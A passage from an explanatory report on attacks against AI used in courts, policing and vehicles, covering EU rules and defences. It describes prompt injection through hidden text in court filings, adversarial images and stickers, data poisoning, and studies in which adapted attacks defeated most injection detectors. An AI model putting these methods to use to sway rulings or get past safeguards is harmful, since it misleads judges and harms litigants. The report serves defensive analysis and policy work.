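| Logistic regression | +60.8 | −13.4 | +76.8 | −28.1 |
| Naive Bayes | +25.9 | −6.5 | +77.6 | −41.9 |
| Decision tree | −5.7 | −1.7 | +77.5 | −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | +4.4 | −5.5 | +11.4 | −4.4 |

The newer attack worked on more types of model, but on three of the four it reduced accuracy by 28 points or more, which any routine test would detect. These results required doubling the dataset, although Chan and Tong describe their attack as needing only a small fraction of false data. An attacker with enough control over a court's records to double them could probably find a less conspicuous way to change a score.

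The Broward County experiments all used new models that the researchers had trained on a public dataset. The dataset contains information about defendants and their COMPAS scores, but not COMPAS itself. The researchers did not enter a court's computers, alter official records or change anyone's sentence. None of these studies documents such an attack on a risk tool in a working court.

### Faces, images and recordings

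Police use face recognition to compare a picture, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of known faces. In experiments, the printed spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues made could help an attacker avoid a match or be matched with someone else. At a crime scene, though, the wearer would rarely know which software the police would use or how the frames would appear on camera, and a mask is a simpler way to avoid a match.

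A false match is more serious, because it could cast suspicion on an innocent person. It is also easier to check, since an investigator can compare the two faces and ask where the suspect was at the time. The danger grows if the investigator treats the software's result as proof instead of a lead.

An attacker who manipulates images or recordings may be trying to deceive a person or a model. Forged evidence is made to convince people. In September 2025, a judge in Alameda County, California, dismissed a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The judge had noticed the witness's monotone voice and odd facial movements. The video was not an adversarial example, because its makers had no need to fool a forensic model.

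Attacks on forensic models change the software's output, often with no visible change to the input. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked a detector of AI-generated images that had an AUC of 0.95. With full access to the detector, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by making imperceptible changes to images. The detector then almost always rated a fake as more authentic than a real photograph. An attack designed without access to the detector still reduced the AUC to 0.22. The detector was a research model, and they did not test it on evidence from a court case.

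A forger could make a video that convinces a judge and then alter it to get past a forgery detector. In principle, a party could also alter a genuine photograph so that a detector classifies it as fake, in order to discredit the other side's evidence. An expert could expose either trick by obtaining the original file from the camera or phone, but only if that file still exists.

Courts that rely on transcripts of recordings face a similar problem. A recording altered like those of Carlini and Wagner could cause transcription software to produce false sentences. A lawyer who listened to the recording would notice the error, but someone who searched only the transcripts of hundreds of hours of calls would not. No court case discussed here involved such a recording or an image altered to deceive a forensic detector. If a laboratory kept only the software's result and discarded the file, nobody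 could later test whether the file had been altered.

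## Why does the same attack do more harm in one domain than in another?

A face-matching model can sort holiday photographs or help the police identify a suspect. It does the same calculation in both cases, and the same pair of printed spectacles might fool it. The mistake puts a holiday photograph in the wrong folder, but it may lead to an arrest when the police use the match. The harm an attack can do therefore depends mostly on the domain, meaning the setting in which people or machines use the output, rather than on the model's task, meaning what it computes.

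### One error rate in three settings

The EU's AI Act, in the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For an attack, it is useful to split the probability into parts:

expected harm = N × p × q × L

N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt fools the model, q is the chance that someone or something acts on the wrong output, and L is the average loss when that happens. N × p gives the expected number of component errors, and multiplying that by q gives the expected number of system failures.

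The table applies this formula to an image classifier in three settings, with the same number of attempts and the same error rate under attack in each. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Attempts (N) | Model fooled (p) | Error acted on (q) | Loss each time (L) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo album | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | €1 | €100 |
| Driverless car | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
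| Police identification | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | €50,000 | €250,000 |

In each setting, the attacks fool the model 100 times. Nobody checks where the album software files a picture, so it acts on every error, but it does the least harm. The car's other sensors and its rules catch nearly all of the model's errors, but a crash is so harmful that the expected harm is 2,000 times that of the album software. The expected harm from police use is higher still because, although a false arrest does less harm than a crash in this example, an investigator accepts a wrong match far more often than the car accepts a wrong reading.

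Small changes to the setting can reverse this order. If a second investigator checked every match and independently let through 5 percent of the errors, q would fall to 0.25 percent and the expected harm to €12,500. In practice, two people comparing the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the improvement would be smaller. If the car acted on its camera's output without any other check, q would be 100 percent and the expected harm €200 million.

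The formula is crude in putting injury and imprisonment on the same scale as money. It also uses an average loss, while an attacker can wait for the worst moment, such as when a junction is full of schoolchildren. An attack designed to deceive two sensors at once raises q as well as p, so figures from tests on a single model can't simply be put into the formula.

### What the setting supplies

The harm an attack can do depends on how the particular output is used, so it varies within transport and the courts as well as between them. A car may show a speed limit on the dashboard or drive at that speed. A court may use a model to sort its post or to draft a judgment.

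An attack can do more harm when there is less time to correct the error it causes. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a person might need to notice an error and react. A judge may have weeks to read a draft ruling, but that time only helps if the judge has some reason to doubt the draft, which fluent text with genuine citations doesn't provide.

Switching to a safe state can also keep an error from causing harm. A train can usually stop, while an aircraft in flight can't. A car can pull over in a quiet street but may cause a collision if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway. A court can adjourn, which is harmless in many commercial disputes but unsafe for someone who is waiting in a cell or needs an urgent order against a violent partner.

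The number of attempts depends partly on what the attacker can gain. A litigant who hides text in a petition wants to win a sum of money and knows which case the text may affect. Someone who puts tape on a stop sign can't choose which car will pass next and usually gains nothing from a crash. A larger gain also justifies more work on each attempt, which raises p.

The attacker's access to the model depends on the setting too. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, points out that physical attacks take much more effort than digital ones. An image classifier that accepts uploaded files is therefore easier to fool than the same classifier behind a windscreen. The review also notes that where people rarely inspect the data, as with network traffic, even blatant alterations may go unnoticed.

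Finally, many decisions may depend on one model. Suppose 100 courts each use a different AI tool, and each tool has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious weakness. On average, one court is vulnerable, and the chance that all 100 are vulnerable is practically zero. If all the courts share one tool, the average is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that every court is vulnerable at once. Expected harm is the same in both cases, so comparing expected harm would miss this difference. Attackers also have more reason to study a shared tool, since one successful method works in every court, but its supplier can repair every copy together.

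### A crash and a slanted ruling

A fatal crash is visible and final. A court ruling can be wrong without anyone noticing, but in principle a higher court can correct it. Appeal therefore seems to make attacks on courts less serious. How much less depends on whether anyone discovers the error, as a small addition to the formula shows:

remaining loss = L × (1 − d × r)

Here d is the chance that someone discovers the error in time and r is the share of the loss that a correction would undo. For a death on the road, d is close to 1 and r is 0, so the whole loss remains. For a slanted ruling, suppose that an appeal would undo 80 percent of the loss but the losing party discovers the error only 5 percent of the time. Then 96 percent of the expected loss remains. If the party discovered it half the time, 60 percent would remain. (These numbers are invented too.)

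The losing party can appeal against a mistake in the ruling, and the appeal court can reverse it, without anyone discovering that hidden text influenced a draft. Appeal is least useful where the judge had a choice between several defensible outcomes, because a slanted decision may then contain no error that an appeal court would recognise. An attack may also be discovered too late for an appeal. Many appeal deadlines run out within weeks, and the hidden text in the São Paulo petition went unnoticed for months.

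Detecting an attack can also help prevent later ones. A crash does not always reveal an attack, but investigators examine it, and a manufacturer that finds the cause can update every car with the same software. A litigant whose hidden text works unnoticed can use it again, and so can anyone the litigant tells.

One biased ruling on a small debt is clearly less serious than one death. It is harder to compare a death with a thousand such rulings, or with a single decision to keep someone in prison. Release and compensation don't give back the time already served, so even a successful appeal leaves much of the harm in place.

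### An objection from three injection cases

The law firm Jones Walker, in an analysis republished by Mondaq (2026), examines three cases of prompt injection. No AI read the Connecticut filing, the court's system flagged the Parauapebas petition, and an unscreened document in the vLex test produced a fake login page. The firm attributes the different outcomes to screening and capability rather than venue. Screening means whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it, and capability means what the model may do with its output. The firm calls the courtroom injection "by some distance the least dangerous" of the threats it compares.

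Screening lowers p, because an attempt that never reaches the model can't fool it. Capability mainly affects q, because when other software displays or carries out a model's output, harm can occur without a human mistake. Neither replaces L. A fake login page on a recipe website might expose someone's saved recipes, while the same page in a legal assistant could expose confidential work for clients. According to Jones Walker, more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments use vLex's platform.

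The three cases also can't show that the domain is unimportant, because all three come from legal work, two from courts and one from a research tool for lawyers. A fair test would have to compare systems with similar screening and capability in different domains, such as a court and a film-review site.

Jones Walker's account shows that the factors overlap. Capability affects the size of the loss as well as its probability, since a model that can only write a summary can't steal a password. The domain affects screening, because a court has to accept documents from people who want to influence it. The firm advises lawyers to treat the statement that a court does not use AI "as a date rather than a defense". In Connecticut, the probability of a successful attack was zero only because the court used no model. If the court adopts one, that probability will rise, while the harm from a wrong judgment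 will stay the same.

### Where the task does matter

Some tasks give an attacker many more values to manipulate than others. Lohn observed that models with few inputs often resist evasion better for that reason, and that their owners have a better chance of noticing poisoned data. The collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft have very few inputs, while image models have very many.

The task also limits the choice of model. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, decision trees or lists of rules outperform neural networks in most applications that use tabular data, as in finance or health care, and people can read them. They can't compete with neural networks on images and speech. A court that wants a risk score could therefore use a model that a defence lawyer can check line by line, but a carmaker has no such option for recognising pedestrians.

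These differences affect p, but not how much harm a successful attack does. Because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, a task that was easier to attack could raise the expected harm in each row of the table at most tenfold. Even if every attempt fooled the photo album, the expected harm would be €1,000, still far below the car's. There is no such limit on how much a harder task could reduce the harm. If a task allowed a model that no attacker could fool, the expected harm would be zero however high the stakes.

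### Integrity levels

For decades, safety engineers have graded equipment by the consequences of its failure. In European railway standards, safety functions have a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. At level 4, which interlocking usually has to meet, a dangerous failure must occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation. Aviation uses development assurance levels from E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for those whose failure could be catastrophic. On large airliners, a catastrophic failure must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause one.

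The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, shows most clearly how a system's use determines its grade. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and for how hard it is for people to keep control (1 to 3). The standard combines these ratings in a table that gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For totals below 7, normal quality management is enough.

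Suppose a wrong output from a car's camera system could contribute to a fatal crash (severity 3) in a very common driving situation (exposure 4). If nearly every driver could easily correct the error, the control rating is 1 and the total is 8, which means level B. In a car without a driver, nobody can correct the error, so the control rating rises to 3, the total to 10 and the level to D, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

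These ratings correspond roughly to q and L, but they contain nothing like N because they were designed for accidental faults. A rate of one failure in a billion hours does not protect against someone who can cause the failure on purpose. Exposure is misleading for the same reason, since an attacker can create or wait for a situation that is rare in normal driving. For software, the levels mostly determine how rigorously engineers must develop and check it, and do not measure how often the finished program fails.

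### Security rules for vehicles, railways and aviation

Separate rules cover deliberate attacks on vehicles. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including those from suppliers, and monitor vehicles for attacks after sale. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages, but focuses on communication channels, software updates, and the data and code inside the vehicle. A doctored road sign fits this list poorly because the attacker doesn't tamper with the car itself.

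For railways, the European specification TS 50701 divides a system into zones and gives each a target security level. The levels come from industrial security standards, which define them by the kind of attacker they protect against rather than the harm an attack could do. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, level 2 against deliberate attacks with simple means, and level 4 against skilled, well-funded and highly motivated attackers. The Polish radio-stop function, which anyone with a suitable transmitter could trigger, would not have reached level 2. The specification is guidance, but NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires larger railway companies to manage such risks and report serious incidents.

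Since February 2026, EU aviation rules called Part-IS have required airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic control providers to identify and manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety. Like the car and rail rules, Part-IS makes organisations responsible for finding their own weaknesses. None of these rules sets a limit on how often an attacker may fool a learned model.

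### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by its use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how the Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an outside assessment before sale.

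The annex treats the same task differently in different settings. It classes identifying people at a distance by their faces as high-risk, but not confirming that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. The high-risk list also includes systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It includes some police tools, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will reoffend, and safety components used in managing road traffic.

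The European Commission can add uses in these areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed. It must consider many of the factors discussed above, including whether a person can override the system, how many people the system could harm, whether they can opt out, and whether the law offers them redress. It must also consider how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and under the Act it can't count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

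The criteria for listing a use leave out what an attacker could gain. They also give weight to harm already reported, so a visible crash counts for more than a slanted ruling that nobody noticed. The Commission can still list a use despite these problems, but a list based on reported harm will tend to lag behind attacks that are hard to detect.

### The exemption for narrow procedural tasks

A use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify for this exemption, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. The supplier decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons. Systems that profile individuals never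 qualify, which rules out most risk scores.

The Act required the Commission to explain these conditions by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to the law firm Freshfields, narrow procedural tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting documents into set categories. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that under the draft, human involvement alone does not take a listed use out of the high-risk category. A judge's signature alone would therefore not exempt a court tool that drafts rulings.

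The exemption makes sense for accidental errors, but an attacker may find a minor step useful. Text extraction, for example, seems purely procedural, but it turns invisible text in a PDF into ordinary text that a later model will read. An attacker might also trick a sorting tool into filing an urgent application with routine post. The draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to Cuatrecasas, a third law firm, a system loses the exemption if it is part of a larger one whose combined output materially influences an individual decision. An extraction program built into a drafting tool would then be subject to the same rules as the tool. A separate program that a court bought from another supplier might still be exempt, depending on where a regulator drew the boundary of the larger system.

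### Separate treatment of cars, trains and aircraft

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to driverless cars, even though they can kill people. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU regulates motor vehicles, rail systems and civil aviation through each sector's own law. For high-risk systems in these products, the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and security take effect only through those laws. When the Commission writes new technical rules for cars or trains, it must take those requirements "into account".

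This gives the sectors some freedom, and there is a good argument for it. Vehicle, rail and aviation authorities already test whole products, including the brakes and rules that keep a component error from becoming a system failure. A general AI regulator would have to learn how to do this from the beginning. But a duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to meet them, and its effect depends on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

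The division can also separate closely related systems. A model that controls traffic lights as a safety component falls directly under Annex III because it helps to manage road traffic, while one that recognises those lights from inside a car falls under vehicle law. In aviation, the Act's list of product laws covers only unmanned civil aircraft, but other provisions oblige the Commission to consider the Act's requirements when it makes aviation rules more generally. A 2026 amendment extended that duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* sets out. The amendment also moved machinery into the group with its own sectoral rules.

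### The attacks named in Article 15

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans for accidental errors and faults. It also requires resilience against deliberate attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change a system's use, output or performance. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, flaws in the model and attacks on confidentiality.

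The Act doesn't name prompt injection here, but Article 15 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. Hidden text in a petition fits that description, so it is probably covered. It is less certain whether the article covers changes made by insiders. When the US immigration agency ICE removed the option to recommend release from its own risk tool, no unauthorised outsider was involved. A similar change in Europe would have to fall under other duties, such as those on risk management and human oversight.

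Article 15 sets no numerical limit on successful attacks. Protection has to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks". This lets a regulator demand more from a police system than from a less dangerous one, but a supplier cannot easily tell when it has done enough.

The EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote face-identification system before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration and border authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate, even though a mistake by these authorities could put an innocent person in a cell.

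None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment sets the start date for the requirements at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date. The duty to consider the Act's requirements when writing rules for cars, trains and aircraft has applied since 27 July 2026. Systems already in use when the requirements begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A court that installed an AI tool in 2026 could use it unchanged for almost four years before these requirements applied.

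### The state of Europe's aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ties the required evidence to how a system is used more closely than the general law does. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance" on the system. An AI tool may need no formal approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it does need approval if a safety-related activity relies on that output without such a check. In the formula, this means the required evidence depends on q and L, even when the model is identical.

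EASA also divides AI into four levels by the role people play. At level 0 it processes information with no link to a decision, at level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it acts under human supervision, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency warns that a person "in the loop" also needs a realistic role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover.

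These principles are not yet binding rules. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the AI Act's requirements. EASA says the proposal is meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that the Act names and to create a framework that could later extend to others. In June 2026, the agency proposed a third issue of its AI guidance. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would come in 2026 to build the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. The agency's September 2026 paper lists the November proposal and the June guidance, but no second proposal or adopted specifications.

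## What protects these systems, and how well?

EU rules require suppliers to protect high-risk systems against attack, but largely let suppliers choose the defences. A defence can make the model harder to fool or stop the model's errors from causing harm.

### Training on attacked examples

The best-tested way to strengthen an image model is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns. Mądry and colleagues described it as a minimisation with the attacker's maximisation inside it:

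minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S ]

For each batch of images, the training program searches for the permitted changes that raise the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. If the search takes ten steps, training needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, measures how much the defenses help on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3 percent of its range.

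| Model | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78 | 0 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Top of the ranking, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Even the top model gets more than a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, although its developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data.

In the table, defending a model seems to lower its accuracy on unattacked images by about one percentage point, but the top model is a much larger network than the undefended one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares defended models more fairly, with undefended ones of the same design. The average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The loss was greater on ImageNet even though the attacker there could change each value only half as much. The defended ImageNet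 models were right 73.1 percent of the time without an attack and 46.7 percent under attack.

These figures give a rough idea of when the defence is worthwhile. If an undefended model fails on every attacked image and all errors do equal harm, adversarial training on ImageNet reduces total errors only when at least 15 percent of images are attacks. Few cameras on public roads face a rate near that. However, an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most harm, so in some systems the defence may be worth the extra errors on unattacked images.

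The protection also covers only the kind of change used in training. A good score may reflect a weak test. Four of the defended models in the ranking classify less than 2 percent of images correctly under its standard attacks. Another model's score fell from 71.3 percent to 64.2 percent when testers added attacks designed for the model it was based on.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer, however clever the attacker. Exact proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks are not feasible for large image models. Randomised smoothing offers a statistical alternative. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and uses the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change smaller than R can alter this answer:

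R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is:

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

Changing the image shifts all of its noisy copies by the same amount. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, which in the worst case is just enough to reduce the leading answer's share from 90 percent to 50 percent. A smaller shift leaves that answer in the lead.

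The operator has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A useful estimate can take thousands of runs of the model per image, which is slow for a moving car. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the images harder to classify.

The certified radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. In a colour photograph with 150,000 values, a change equal to the certified radius of 0.64, spread evenly, would move each value by 0.0017, less than half the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 colour values by 0.5 makes a change of √(1,200 × 0.25), or about 17. This is 27 times the certified radius, although the sticker covers less than 1 percent of the picture.

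A certificate for small pixel changes does not apply to a sticker or to words printed on a sign. It is even less relevant to text in a document, because text has no pixel values and a single added word can reverse its meaning. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong.

Other kinds of certificate cover the larger changes in the CIFAR-10 test, but they can greatly reduce accuracy. One model in the ranking provably classifies 32.2 percent of the images correctly under any permitted attack, but it gets only 44.7 percent right without an attack.

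### Defending language models

Developers of language models often screen incoming text with a separate detector, which blocks anything that resembles an injected instruction. They may also mark untrusted text with special characters, or repeat the user's request after it, to help the model tell documents from instructions. Another approach is to restrict what the model can do, in case it follows the attacker's instructions.

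*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden content. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but against fixed lists of known attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and learned from failed attempts, it defeated most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

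Two marking methods let through as little as 1 percent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 percent for fixed attacks to 96 percent for adapted ones. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time, and combining detectors did not solve the problem.

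This test was severe because the attackers had ample computing power and could see each detector's confidence scores. A litigant who files one petition and never sees the court's draft has far less information for refining an attack. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the hidden text that courts have found is unsophisticated. Sagin advises lawyers to tell their AI tool to treat an attached document only as material for analysis. This instruction may similarly stop a crude command, but probably not one written to get around it.

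In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker had less information and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. PIGuard, the detector that had done best in the earlier study, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 percent of the adapted ones. Of the five defences that had stopped all or nearly all of the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent also withstood the adapted ones.

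Progent restricts the agent's actions to those that fit the user's request, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard attacks on an agent with Progent succeeded 4.2 percent of the time and adapted ones 2.6 percent. Without Progent, the rate was 58 percent in the most vulnerable of three applications. The adapted attacks were all of one hand-written type, so a better one might succeed more often.

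Such limits work best when the user asks for something specific. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required instead of naming an action. A program can't easily block unwanted actions if the request permits almost anything.

Ordinary code can also check the model's answer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which attackers tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when code checked each answer before delivery. However, code can find a known password in an answer far more easily than it can detect a missing legal argument.

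Newer models resist attacks better but are also better at attacking. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had 16 AI agents share notes while attacking a model in 100 scenarios. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, it withstood the first 150 attempts in 87 percent of scenarios and all 320 in 66 percent. Attackers based on three weaker Gemini models never defeated it within 150 attempts. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, withstood the full attack by Gemini 4 Argon in only 1 percent of scenarios.

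The team switched off the extra defences that Google runs outside its models, so a finished product might resist the attacks better. The attackers also only had to trigger a harmless action, which a model may be less likely to refuse than a harmful one. A litigant can't submit 320 versions of a petition and compare the court's drafts, but if the court uses a commercial model, the litigant can buy access to the same model and test the versions on it.

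### Redundancy and cross-checks

Suppose an attack fools each of two obstacle detectors one time in ten. If their failures are independent, it fools both one time in a hundred. In general:

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled when the first is)

If an attack fools one detector one time in ten, and a second detector fails in half of those cases, the attack fools both one time in 20. If the second detector fails whenever the first does, the attack still fools both one time in ten, so the second adds no protection. Two cameras with similar models may fail together almost that often, while a camera and a lidar have less in common.

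The designer also has to decide what the vehicle does when its detectors disagree. The table shows how often an attack would succeed under each of three rules, assuming it fooled each detector one time in ten, independently of the others.

| Rule for braking | Hiding a real obstacle | Faking an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two detectors reports an obstacle | 1% | 19% |
| Both detectors report it | 19% | 1% |
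| At least two of three report it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Braking on any report of a hazard suits a train better than a car on a motorway, where an attacker could easily use false reports to make the car brake suddenly.

A cross-check compares measurements of the same thing, such as the camera's and the lidar's estimates of the distance to the car ahead. Sensors always disagree slightly, so the system has to tolerate some difference. If it tolerates two metres, an attacker can shift the car's apparent position by almost two metres without raising an alarm. The frustum attack exploited a larger gap of this kind in the camera's distance estimates. The system can also compare readings over time, since a real car does not suddenly appear ten metres ahead on an empty road.

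### Conventional limits around a model

A limit is a fixed rule, outside the model, that overrides dangerous outputs. Railway interlocking is one example, and the rules that kept the simulated cars on course despite misleading patches are another. For a car, a simple limit is never to drive too fast to stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear. If d is the clear distance and a the braking deceleration, and reaction time is ignored, the highest safe speed is:

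v = √(2ad)

If a car's speed is capped so that it can stop within the clear road ahead, then with 40 metres of clear road and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the cap is 21.9 metres per second, or 79 km/h. A doctored sign showing 130 km/h could not make the car exceed that speed, even if it fooled the vision model.

The rule is easy to test because it has no learned components. But it relies on sensors to measure the clear distance, so an attacker who hides an obstacle from them defeats it. It also protects only against the danger its designers had in mind, as the simulated cars showed when they stopped needlessly.

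### Training data and records

To prevent poisoning, developers can restrict who may add or label training data and record where each item came from. They can also store a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, hashes show whether someone has replaced a page since the list was made, but not whether the page was already poisoned.

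Filtering out suspicious text can fail to stop an attack even if it removes 90 percent of the poisoned documents. An attacker who gets 2,500 into the raw data would still have 250 left, which was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Good records also make it possible to investigate a suspicious decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for agencies that use AI to assess funding applications. The design could also suit court filings. The agency stores a hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text that the model read. Secure hardware then produces a signed record of the model, its instructions and its answer. An auditor could confirm that nobody had swapped the model or altered the answer. Bicakci notes that the record does not show that the assessment was fair.

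Brazilian courts have no common procedure for preserving a suspicious file, locking the version of the AI tool or running the file again under controlled conditions, as Newton Pereira Ramos Neto and colleagues note in CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias I* (2026), a volume of conference papers.

Incident reports also help other organisations protect themselves. After the Parauapebas judgment made the white-text method widely known, other Brazilian courts could look for it too.

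### How well do people catch the errors?

A person can catch errors that no engineer foresaw, but a driver may have only seconds to do so. A judge has more time but may stay too close to a draft because it was the first proposal they saw, an effect called anchoring. One Los Angeles judge, who had not used the Learned Hand drafting tool, told the Los Angeles Times that even a rejected draft becomes "your reference point". *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites several studies of anchoring in jurors and professional judges.

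Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The AI was simulated, so the results don't predict error rates in a hospital. But a successful attack on a court's tool would create similar conditions, because the tool would be reliable in most cases and wrong in the one the attacker chose.

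In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested a task closer to a judge's work. Participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with advice from a fictitious AI system. In the first experiment, the advice was right in two cases and wrong in the third. Wrong advice made people less accurate, especially if they saw it before giving their own judgment. The 150 participants in that experiment were members of the public, so the effect on judges could be larger or smaller.

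Agudo and colleagues also report that officials who use RisCanvi, a Catalan tool for assessing prisoners, disagree with it only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates high-risk reoffend. This suggests that officials trust the tool too much but doesn't prove it, since they may have good reason to agree with many of its other ratings.

These experiments suggest that judges should write down a provisional view before opening an AI draft. This would take up much of the time the tool is meant to save, and overloaded courts have little to spare. In Los Angeles, court lawyers spend an average of four minutes on each request for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. They have to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages.

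In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it. Working with court staff, they built an assistant that checks each requirement for a default judgment and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster than those without it.

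The trial measured help with ordinary errors, not resistance to an attack. But the assistant's design makes tampering easier to detect than in a free-form summary, which gives the reviewer no passage to check when it omits an argument. The assistant flags any requirement for which it finds too little evidence, so injected text would have to make it report nonexistent evidence to hide a defect. A reviewer could catch this by opening the cited passage.

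### Screening filings or verifying the output

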